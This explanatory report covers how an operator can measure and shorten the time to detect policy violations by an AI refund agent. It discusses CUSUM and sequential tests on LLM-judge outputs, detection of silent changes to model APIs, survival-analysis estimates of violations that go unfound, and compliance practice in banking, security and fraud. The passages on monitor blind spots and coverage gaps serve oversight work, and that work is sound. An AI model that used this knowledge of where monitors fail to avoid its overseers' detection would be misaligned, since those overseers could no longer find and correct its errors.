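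Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Suppose the judge normally flags 1% of decisions, or about 200 a day with a standard deviation of 14. A limit three standard deviations above the average, at 242 flags, produces a false alarm about once in 600 days. If the flag rate doubles, the count reaches about 400 and the chart detects the change on the first full day. A rise to 1.1% adds only 20 flags a day, and the chart takes about 15 days on average to detect it. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, attribute this weakness to the chart using only the current measurement.

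In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at zero and changes with each observation x:

new sum = max(0, old sum + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the change and p₁(x) is its probability afterwards. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. In a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%, each flag adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and each unflagged decision subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.010. While the rate is 1%, the net change averages about −0.31 per 100 decisions, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 2% it averages about +0.39, and the sum climbs. A CUSUM designed for the small rise to 1.1%, with as few false alarms as the Shewhart chart above, would take between five and six days to detect that rise instead of 15.

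The average number of observations until an alarm is called the average run length. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false and a long run length is good. After a change, a short one is good. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how short the delay can be for a given average time between false alarms. Nobody knows in advance when the change will come, so he considered the worst case over all possible change times and all earlier observations. As false alarms become very rare, the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches

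delay ≈ ln(mean number of observations between false alarms) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides on average. If the flag rate moves from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is about 0.0039. If the retailer accepts one false alarm per million decisions, the logarithm is 13.8 and the delay is about 3,500 decisions, or a little over four hours. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Page's method reaches Lorden's limit as false alarms become rare, and that George Moustakides later proved it exactly optimal by the same criterion.

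The formula overestimates the delay in this example. It corresponds to an alarm threshold of 13.8, which guarantees at least a million decisions between false alarms but gives about 400 million. Lowering the threshold to about 7.8 produces the intended rate of one false alarm per million decisions and reduces the mean delay to roughly 1,800 decisions. An operator should therefore use the formula for a first estimate and then simulate the chart on its own data.

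Page's method also requires a guess at the size of the change. If the flag rate rises only to 1.1%, a sum designed to detect a rise to 2% still falls on average, and an alarm comes only by chance. The calculation also assumes that observations are independent, but customers with the same kind of complaint often arrive together.

### False alarms and the review queue

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/D to the delay. For the rise from 1% to 2%, the retailer can go from a false alarm every five days to one every 50 days with only about 590 decisions, or 42 minutes, of added delay. For the rise to 1.1%, D is about 80 times smaller, so the same improvement adds more than two days. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also finds long average delays for faint changes and short ones for strong changes.

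False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose the retailer sends every flag to a reviewer, and the judge catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of proper decisions. After the faulty update, the reviewers receive about 200 false flags and 16 real ones a day. If they instead read 200 random decisions a day, they would see only one violation every five days on average. But each flag has to wait for a reviewer, which adds to the delay.

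If flags arrive at random and checking times vary, a standard approximation for the average time to confirmation, in hours, is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both rates per hour. The 216 flags a day amount to nine an hour, so with enough staff around the clock to check ten an hour, the average time to confirmation is one hour. If false flags rise from 1% to 1.1% of proper decisions, arrivals reach about 9.8 an hour and the average rises to six hours. At 1.2%, more flags arrive than the staff can check, and the backlog grows every day. Detection latency would hardly differ between these cases, because it only covers the time up to the alert.

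### Sequential tests on model outputs

A common way to monitor a stream is to run an ordinary significance test after every new observation. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a test of this kind on simulated streams of 1,200 scored items. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot responses and 67% of the streams of text summaries.

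Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because the operator can check them after every observation without increasing the chance of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises one such method, E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues. After each step of a model's work, a second model scores the work so far. E-valuator divides the probability of those scores in a failing run by their probability in a successful run, and raises an alarm once the ratio reaches 1/α. For α = 0.1 the threshold is 10, and a successful run has at most a 10% chance of reaching it, however long it lasts. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the two probabilities are estimated from past runs.

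Li used a related test to distinguish a decline in the product from a change in the judge. Li kept 200 items with fixed human ratings and had the current judge rescore one after every fifth item in the stream. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings suggests that the judge has changed.

The time to detect a change in the judge depended heavily on the size of the change. Each experiment had 60 runs, with the change occurring after item 300.

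| Change in the judge | Median delay, chatbot responses | Median delay, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Large artificial drop in scores | 120 items | 140 items |
| Stricter scoring instructions | 370 items | 205 items |
| Replacement by another Gemini model | 498 items | 555 items |

The test detected the model replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The delays exclude the 10 missed runs. The test also raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley, a classical detector that Li calibrated to a similar standard, detected the replacement in 8% of runs on responses and 40% on summaries.

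Checking the judge less often led to wrong diagnoses as well as longer delays. With 50 rated items and one check every 20 items, the median delay for the large drop in scores on chatbot responses rose from 120 to 420 items. In 48 of 60 runs, the system wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product. A retailer that trusted this diagnosis might roll back an agent that was working properly.

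Li also tested a fall in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when the more expensive judge scored 30% of items. A monitor that tested each topic separately could detect it with the same sampling. For the refund agent, this is a reason to track flags separately by shop or type of decision, although each extra chart adds false alarms.

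When a delay is measured in items, its length in time depends on how many decisions the agent makes a day. A delay of 500 items lasts 36 minutes for an agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day, but ten days for a clinic's booking agent that makes 50.

Delays can also be measured within a single answer. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied the delay between the start of a made-up statement and an alarm, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The test data had 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained made-up statements. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 and used Lorden's formula to calculate a lower limit on the delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, when one false alarm is allowed per 100 tokens.

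The best detector took 11.5 tokens on average, nearly nine times as long as the formula predicted. Most of the gap arose because the detector condensed 33 measurements per token into one score and lost much of the information. Neighbouring scores were also strongly correlated, so the formula's assumption of independence did not hold. The usual correction for correlation predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, even further from the measured figure. The formula is therefore useful here as a benchmark, but it does not predict the actual delay well.

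The 11.5-token delay also covers only the 24% of cases that the detector caught. When Itkin counted each miss as lasting until the end of the answer, the detectors' mean delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens is also generous, since the average answer was about 120 tokens long. A developer would probably turn off a detector that interrupted users that often.

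### Silent changes to the underlying model

Many operators rent a model from a provider through an online interface, and the provider may change the model without telling them. Violations can then begin on a day when the operator released nothing. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after such a change, the model described in compliance documents may differ from the one customers use.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared the averages of two adjacent windows of 24 measurements. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute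 terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. A change that just reaches the threshold could take up to about a day to detect, because one window must lie entirely before the change and the other entirely after it. The researchers could not measure the actual delay because nobody outside the providers knew when the changes had happened. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

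Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, so cost is no reason to check less often. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that needs only the model's text. It uses inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a small change to the model can then alter which one it outputs. They tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs one thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

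The same paper describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers for weeks without anyone detecting them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, 200 random reviews a day with 80% sensitivity would find a bad answer in about an hour on average, so a lack of samples seems unlikely to explain a delay of weeks. More probably, the available checks could not distinguish a degraded answer from an ordinary poor one, which means a sensitivity close to zero in the sampling formula.

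A model can change without violating a policy. Many changes are harmless, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention. If an alarm signals a change, the retailer could immediately run a fixed set of policy tests and suspend the agent only if it fails them.

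## Estimating latency when some violations are never found

Once an AI system has run for some months, its operator has a log of actual violations and can average their detection latencies. That average is usually too low, because the log omits violations that nobody has found, and these probably include the slowest ones. Other violations are censored, meaning that they appear in the log without an end time, such as a fault that the retailer has detected but not yet repaired. Recent violations in the log are also skewed towards quick detections, because one that began last week can be there only if someone found it within a week. This effect, called right truncation, makes recent performance look better than it is.

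An operator can estimate how many violations were never found by planting violations or by comparing two independent sources. It can keep censored cases in the calculation by treating their recorded times as minimums. To correct for truncation, it has to compare each latency only with violations that began long enough ago for a latency of that length to have been observed.

### A test with ten planted violations

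In a test with planted violations, the retailer knows how many there are and when each began. Suppose it plants ten unapproved refunds on the same day. Its staff and monitors find six of them, after 1, 2, 2, 4, 7 and 30 days, and four are still undetected on day 60. The mean latency of the six is 7.7 days, but that figure would be the same no matter how many others were still undetected.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, keeps the other four in the calculation. For each day with a detection, it divides the number of violations still undetected afterwards by the number undetected just before, then multiplies these fractions together.

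| Day | Undetected just before | Found that day | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.60 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 × 5/6 = 0.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 × 4/5 = 0.40 |

It takes the retailer 7 days to find half of the violations, so the median latency is 7 days. The median of the six found cases alone would be 3 days. The 90th percentile is more than 60 days. With only ten cases, all these figures are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share still undetected on day 60 runs from 12% to 74%.

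The retailer can't calculate the full mean, because four of the latencies are unknown. It can calculate the mean time undetected within the 60 days, counting each of the four as 60:

(1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 30 + 4 × 60) / 10 = 28.6 days

The full mean is longer, and estimating it requires an assumption about what happens after day 60. A common assumption is that every undetected violation has the same constant chance of detection each day. Dividing the total of 286 undetected days by the six detections then gives a mean of about 48 days. This estimate is unreliable because, under the same assumption, only about 14% of the violations would be found in the first week, and the retailer found 50%. Some violations were apparently much harder to find than others.

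Because all ten violations began together, the last column is the share of the ten that nobody had found. The method is more useful when violations begin on different dates. Suppose the retailer planted one of the four undetected refunds only 5 days before the cut-off. That refund counts as undetected on days 1, 2 and 4 and then drops out of the calculation, so five undetected violations remain just before the detection on day 7, instead of six. The share still undetected is then 0.48 on day 7 and 0.36 on day 30. Leaving the refund out would give 0.44 and 0.33, and treating it as undetected for 60 days would give 0.50 and 0.40.

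The same calculation works for correction latency when some cases are still open at the end of a quarter. *When the Clock Starts Ticking* applies it to 800 simulated business disruptions, some still unresolved on the cut-off date. The method assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. If the retailer cancels a planted test because nobody seems able to find the violation, the estimated latency will be too short.

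### Why recent months look better

Suppose 12 violations begin on the first day of every month, and the retailer always finds six of them after 5 days, three after 40 days and three after 100 days. The agent went live in March. At the end of June, the retailer averages the latencies in its log by the month the violations began, counting each month as 30 days.

| Month of onset | Days since onset | Found so far | Mean latency of those found |
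|---|---|---|---|
| March | 120 | 12 | 37.5 days |
| April | 90 | 9 | 16.7 days |
| May | 60 | 9 | 16.7 days |
| June | 30 | 6 | 5.0 days |

The average falls from 37.5 days to 5, although detection has not improved. The simplest correction is to count only the violations found within a fixed time of onset, using the same limit for every month. With a limit of 30 days, each month has six violations, found after 5 days on average, and the false improvement disappears. But this comparison ignores every detection that took longer than 30 days.

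To include them, the retailer can work backwards from the longest latency. Only March is old enough to show a latency of 100 days, and 9 of its 12 violations, or 3/4, took 40 days or less. March, April and May are all old enough to show a latency of 40 days. The retailer found 27 violations from those months within 40 days, and 18 of them, or 2/3, took only 5 days. Multiplying the two fractions gives a corrected share of 1/2 found within 5 days, compared with 24 out of 36, or 67%, in the uncorrected log. Even the corrected share covers only violations that someone finds within four months, because slower ones can't be in the log yet.

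The retailer can also infer that June's six detections represent about 12 violations. This assumes detection is as fast in June as it was before, so the retailer can't use the estimate to show that detection has become faster. Planting a few violations every month could help show this, because the retailer would know how many it planted.

### Estimating the number missed

Nobody knows the total number of real violations, but two separate ways of finding them can provide an estimate. Biologists use this approach, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals in a first catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

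Suppose that in one year the retailer's monitor finds 40 violations, customers' complaints reveal 30, and 12 are in both groups. Complaints therefore revealed 12 of the monitor's 40 cases, or 30%. If they also reveal 30% of all violations, the 30 cases imply a total of 100:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two sources together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different violations, so with an estimated total of 100, about 42 went undetected. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 65 to 130. The undetected violations also affect the median latency. If all 42 would take longer to find than the others, the median for all 100 is the 50th shortest latency in the log, which is close to the 86th percentile of the 58 entries.

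The formula assumes that violations the monitor finds are as likely as others to cause a complaint. But both sources often find the same easy cases. Suppose 50 of 150 violations are conspicuous and 100 are obscure, and each source finds 60% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each source then finds 40 violations, and if the sources work independently within each group, 19 violations are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 84, which would mean the retailer missed 23 violations, when it actually missed 89.

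Violations that neither source can detect don't affect the estimate. For example, a customer who receives an unapproved refund has little reason to complain, and the monitor can't detect the case if the log has no approval field.

The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor's alerts lead the retailer to correct accounts before customers notice, fewer violations will appear in both sources. Poor record-keeping has the same effect. If the retailer recognises only 9 of the 12 shared cases because some complaints lack an order number, the estimated total rises from 100 to 133.

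A random look-back review is a better second source than complaints, because random selection does not favour the cases the monitor finds easily. If reviewers find 25 violations in a random sample of past decisions and the monitor had flagged 10 of them, the monitor catches about 40% of violations, so its 40 detections again imply a total of about 100. The reviewers still have to recognise the obscure violations when they read them.

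### The criticism of mean time to repair

Even a complete log may not give a reliable average. Engineers who run online services have argued for years about whether this is true of mean time to repair (MTTR). Davidovič tested such averages by simulation in his 2021 report for Google. Davidovič's datasets came from three companies and contained 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

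The simulation compared two random samples of incidents. Davidovič left one unchanged and shortened the incidents in the other by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that helped with every repair. According to the summary in *Measuring Incident Duration*, the averages did not reliably show the improvement, and they often appeared to improve when he had changed nothing. The median and 95th percentile did not work well either.

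Courtney Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) describes repeating the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. The average rose in a third of the simulations, even though the incidents in the test group were shorter.

This happens because most incidents are short and a few are very long. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that companies in the 2021 VOID report resolved 53% of incidents within two hours, while the rest formed a long tail. In such data, the standard deditation can be about twice the mean. With 100 incidents in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 26% of the mean. A real improvement of 10% will look like a deterioration about 35% of the time, which is close to what Nash found.

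*MTTR* (2024), a blog post on the same problem, shows how convincing a false trend can be. It simulates 25 incidents a month, with durations drawn from a distribution with a mean of 15 minutes and many extreme values. The monthly average was below 5 minutes at first, rose to about 12 in the third month, improved steadily until the eighth and became much worse in the twelfth. The distribution was the same throughout, but a manager could easily have found an explanation for each change.

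Critics also object that duration is a poor indicator of harm. Nash found almost no correlation between the length and the severity of about 7,000 incidents. One company's average looked very bad for a quarter because updating some logs had taken 116 hours. Nash therefore recommends studying incidents individually. That seems right for an operator with four violations a year, which can learn more from four detailed timelines than from their average.

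Practitioners still argue about MTTR. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, both guests complained that a keynote speaker had brought the metric back. The host agreed with them but pointed out that people still use MTTR to make decisions.

### When averages are useful

Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, traces MTTR to factories, where the same parts broke repeatedly and took a predictable time to fix. An average is informative under those conditions. *Measuring Incident Duration* cites hard-disk failures at the storage company Backblaze as a modern case with enough data, and argues that before operators give up on measuring duration, they should ask how many incidents they need.

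Its simulated incidents had a median length of about 70 minutes, and 5% lasted more than nine hours. The simulation compared geometric means, which average the logarithms of the times and so give extreme cases less weight. An improvement counted as detected if the geometric mean fell by a statistically significant amount.

| Reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
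|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect 4,000 incidents before a change and 4,000 after it. Eighty such organisations could collect them in one year, provided they all timed incidents the same way. A single organisation could detect a 50% reduction within two years, but its estimate of the size would still be uncertain. The measured reduction ranged from 7% to 74% across the simulations.

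These results depend on the assumption that the logarithms of incident times follow a normal distribution. *MTTR* suggests that real incident times have a heavier tail, in which case averages would need far more data, but offers no evidence for this. The simulation also assumes that every incident is in the log with its final duration. In the test with ten planted violations, four latencies had no final value, so the retailer could not calculate a geometric mean for all ten.

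For the retailer, an average works best for the time between a flag from the model judge and an employee's confirmation, because the retailer handles about 200 flags a day and checking one is much like checking another. But there may be only five faults a year like the dropped approval step, each with its own cause, so their average latency would be a poor guide to the next one's.

### Onset ranges, severity and affected decisions

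Nash also criticises the times themselves, because people often decide afterwards when an incident started and ended. For the hardship waivers, the retailer has only a range of 42 to 90 days, and entering the midpoint of 66 would hide the uncertainty. The retailer can instead calculate its median latency twice, once with the earliest possible onset for every fault and once with the latest, and publish both results.

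Sometimes the date a violation began is unknown. If the logs go back 90 days and the violation is already present in the oldest ones, the retailer knows only that the latency was at least 90 days. The retailer can enter the case in the Kaplan–Meier calculation as it would a violation that went undetected for 90 days and then dropped out of the test.

Serious and trivial violations also need separate figures. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident-management software, recommends reporting the median and 90th percentile for each level of severity alongside the mean. This works only with enough cases. If the retailer divides 20 violations among four levels, each level has five on average, and the 90th percentile of five cases is close to the slowest one. Listing all five latencies would be more informative. The retailer should also assign severity from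 the rule and the amount of money involved, before anyone calculates the latency. Otherwise an employee may grade a violation as minor because nobody noticed it for months.

Counting every fault once gives too little weight to long ones. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, considers a service whose outages have a median length of 30 minutes and a 99th percentile of ten hours. The average outage lasts just over an hour. But a longer outage affects more customers, and Brooker calculates that customers experience an average of about six hours. (This is the full length of the outage. His formula counts only the time remaining when a customer arrives, which gives about three hours.)

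The same effect applies to violations. Suppose ten faults each cause 30 unapproved refunds a day, and the retailer detects and stops nine of them after one day and the tenth after 91 days. The mean latency per fault is 10 days. But the tenth fault causes 2,730 of the 3,000 unapproved refunds, so the mean weighted by refunds is 83 days. Faults can also differ in how many violations they cause per day, so the operator should publish the number of affected decisions next to each latency.

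### Meeting a target without detecting violations sooner

Judging staff by a latency target gives them a reason to change how they record cases. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that MTTR creates perverse incentives, particularly when incidents are rare.

A company can meet a containment target by opening cases late. Suppose the retailer promises to contain every violation within 12 hours of opening a case. It took 21 hours after the alert to contain the unapproved refunds, so it would miss the target if an employee opened the case at the time of the alert. If the employee opened the case 19 hours later, the official containment time would be two hours. The retailer can prevent this by measuring from the first alert or complaint instead of the case's opening time. Similarly, Rootly notes that engineers can meet a target for acknowledging alerts by acknowledging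 every one quickly, whether or not they then deal with it.

The operator can also narrow the definition of a violation. If the retailer decides that unapproved refunds below $300 no longer count, the log will no longer include hard-to-spot cases such as the $260 refund, and the average may fall. After a change like this, the operator should recalculate earlier periods under the new definition so that readers can compare periods.

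In a guide to MTTR, Datadog gives two other reasons why an average may fall even if work is no faster. The operator may have loosened its definition of "resolved", or many trivial incidents may have entered the log. For example, ten serious violations with a mean latency of 20 days and 90 trivial ones that take an hour each average about two days. Staff could also lower the average by recording one 30-day fault as thirty one-day faults, but the definition of onset rules this out.

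The average can also stay high, or even rise, when an operator improves. *Rethinking MTTR* argues that Google has not brought its MTTR close to zero after years of work because new features keep causing new kinds of incidents. Prevention can raise the average if it removes the easy cases. Suppose the retailer has eight faults a year that it finds in a day and two that take 30 days, for a mean of 6.8 days. If it prevents the eight, the mean rises to 30 days, although customers are better off.

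A target for average latency also discourages look-back reviews. Suppose the retailer's log contains 20 violations with a mean latency of 3 days, and a review of old records then finds two more that began 200 days earlier. The mean rises to about 21 days, so a manager judged on that target is better off skipping the review. The retailer can reduce this incentive by reporting violations from look-back reviews separately and stating how much of its past record it has searched.

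## Compliance monitoring in security, fraud and finance, and the legal reporting deadlines

Banks and other regulated firms run compliance programmes in which one group does the business and a separate group tests whether it follows the rules, so they cannot easily let a manager skip a look-back review to avoid worsening an average. Security firms and fraud examiners have also published detection times for many years. All this evidence concerns violations by people, so only part of it applies to AI systems.

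### From a written rule to a closed finding

Compliance programmes vary, but most follow a similar sequence, which the retailer with the refund agent could adopt.

The retailer would start with a register that lists every obligation with the controls that enforce it. For the refund rule, one control is a payment system setting that rejects any refund above $200 without an approval identifier. Another is a program that searches the log every hour for refunds that got through anyway. Each control has a named owner and a source of evidence. The register is most useful for showing which obligations have no control. If the rule against refunds to accounts under investigation has none, the retailer will learn of a violation only by accident or from a complaint.

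Compliance staff then decide how often to test each control, with the most frequent tests where a failure would do the most damage. Their schedule sets the detection latency for anything the automatic checks miss. A quarterly test that catches every fault finds one about 45 days after the fault begins, on average, and a yearly test takes about six months. The staff need to test whether a control would work and whether it did work. They can test the first by trying to get a $260 refund without approval in a copy of the system, and the second by checking a sample of 50 real refunds from the log for approvals.

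Every failed test, confirmed alert and justified complaint goes into an exceptions log, with its times and the policy version. The log should also include exceptions the retailer has granted on purpose, each with an expiry date. Without an expiry date, permission to skip approvals during a busy holiday week could remain in force until summer.

Escalation times depend on severity. The retailer might require an employee to check any alert about payments within one hour, and the head of payments to suspend the agent within four hours if violations are continuing. An alert about a badly worded greeting could wait a week. With the four-hour limit, the retailer would have contained the unapproved refunds by 18:00 on Wednesday instead of 11:00 on Thursday, preventing about 21 refunds at the rate of 30 a day. An overdue alert should go to a more senior person automatically, because the employee who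 missed the deadline may not report it.

The purpose of root-cause analysis is to find out why the violation was possible. The faulty update dropped the approval step, but it went live only because nobody had tested it with an unapproved refund. The missing release test matters more for the future, since other updates may have gone out without such a test.

The cause also determines what the look-back review has to cover. If only Monday's update was faulty, staff can limit the search to refunds above $200 since Monday at 09:00, in every shop that received the update. If the cause was a missing release test, they also have to search the periods after earlier updates. The retailer learns from the review when the violations began, how many decisions were affected and which customers need redress. It should set the scope before the search starts, so that nobody can stop at a convenient date.

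Finally, someone outside the team that made the repair decides whether to close the finding. This reviewer repeats the failed test, checks that the look-back review is complete, and may wait to see whether the repaired control works in daily use. If the reviewer requires 30 days without a violation, the finding stays open for at least that long after the repair. A careful programme can therefore have a long average time to closure even if it contains violations within hours.

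### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks apply many of these steps to quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. The main US guidance on these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued together, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

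The new text keeps effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. Reviewers normally validate a model before its first use. A bank that needs a model urgently may use it before validation, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its estimates with real outcomes and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if the two diverge too far. The guidance also describes a model inventory, and documentation that tracks recommendations, responses and exceptions.

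The guidance gives no escalation times, does not mention look-back reviews, and is not enforceable. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It separately excludes software that only applies fixed rules. If a bank ran the retailer's refund system, the guidance would cover a statistical fraud score that the agent consults, but not the agent itself or the program that searches its log for missing approvals.

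The OCC has since addressed generative and agentic AI in a framework for its examiners, dated 4 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), banks should consider how they would detect and contain AI failures, keep records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, and have procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that examiners should treat AI risks as part of the risks banks already manage, such as operational and compliance risk.

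India's central bank included these systems in its general guidance. Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the final text calls for human oversight and verification of outputs when a model generates content or acts on its own. A bank that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test its outputs against benchmarks, but remains accountable for the results. This testing option is useful for the many AI operators who rent their models.

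Effective challenge and the inventory are easy to apply to AI decisions. So is the advice to look for dependencies that several models share, because two agents that rely on the same rented model may fail at the same time.

Comparing estimates with outcomes applies less well to AI policy violations. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the model has performed badly, although nobody can point to one wrong prediction. The refund rule, by contrast, applies to each refund separately. A borrower also eventually repays or defaults, but nothing that happens after an unapproved refund may reveal that it broke the rule, so a person or a program has to compare the refund with the policy.

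Validation results also go out of date faster for an AI operator than for a bank that builds its own loan-default model and decides when to change it, because the operator's provider may update the model without notice. The operator therefore needs to repeat its policy tests on a schedule as well as before its own releases.

### Trade surveillance

Trade surveillance resembles AI monitoring more closely because it checks individual actions against rules. A bank collects its staff's orders and trades from every venue they use. Software searches them for suspicious patterns, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them. An analyst reviews each alert, and the compliance department decides whether to report it.

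The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange or execute trades to have systems for detecting suspicious orders, and to report reasonable suspicions without delay. The detailed rules also require firms to keep their analysis of each case for five years, including their reasons for any decision not to report. If a trade looks suspicious only because of later events, the firm must explain the delay to the authority.

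An AI operator could easily adopt the rule about dismissed cases. Suppose the retailer discovers in June that its agent has been breaking a rule since March. If the records show that an analyst dismissed an alert about it in April, detection took one month and the analyst misjudged the alert. If nobody saw an alert, detection took three months. Without a record of the dismissed alert, the retailer would log three months instead of one, and might buy a better monitor instead of giving its analysts the better instructions they needed.

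In March 2024, US bank regulators fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million for gaps in its trade surveillance between 2014 and 2023. The bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. Surveillance software cannot flag an order it never receives, so an unmonitored venue produces no alerts and looks like one without misconduct. The retailer can check for gaps in coverage by comparing totals. If its payment provider processed 20,000 refunds yesterday and the monitor received 19,400, the monitor missed 600, however accurate it was on the rest.

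Some features of trade surveillance do not apply to the retailer's agent. Analysts often have to judge a trader's intention, because traders also cancel orders for legitimate reasons, but the refund rule requires no such judgement. Traders may behave better because they know they are being watched, an effect an operator cannot count on with an AI agent. A bank can dismiss a dishonest trader, but the retailer may run the same agent in 50 shops, so a violation in one shop is a reason to search the records of all 50.

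### How long intruders stay in a network

The median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's report for 2025 comes from attacks that its consultants investigated that year. It leaves out the time needed to remove the attacker. The sample excludes undetected intrusions and those that victims handled without hiring Mandiant.

Detection time differs greatly depending on who discovers the intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while the median was 25 days when an outsider told them.

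Help Net Security also reports that the figure for outside notification was 11 days in 2024, but the increase to 25 days may reflect a change in categories. The previous edition of M-Trends gave a median of 26 days for notification by outside parties such as the police and five days for notification by the attackers. The 11 days probably combine the two groups. If the 25 days exclude notification by attackers, outside notification was about as slow in both years.

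Mandiant found that in 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A ransom note ends the dwell time even if the victim's monitoring has failed. The median dwell time can therefore fall when ransomware becomes more common, without any improvement in monitoring.

The mix of cases also affects the long-term trend. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Mandiant's median detection time was 416 days about 15 years ago and 11 days in 2024. It attributes the fall partly to better monitoring and partly to attacks such as ransomware that come to light quickly. Mandiant links the rise to 14 days in 2025 largely to long espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups it observed. An AI operator's average detection time can likewise fall if violations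 that customers report quickly, such as wrong payments, become a larger share of the total.

### How long frauds last

Frauds by employees usually last much longer. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median time from start to detection was 12 months. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years.

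The association surveyed its certified examiners in 2025 and received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

These conditions probably make the median too high for an ordinary fraud. Longer frauds tend to cost more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds found within six months and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years. Asking for the largest case therefore favours long ones, especially since 29% of the respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. The survey also omits undetected frauds, which lowers the median, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

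ACFE also reports duration by the way a fraud first came to light.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |

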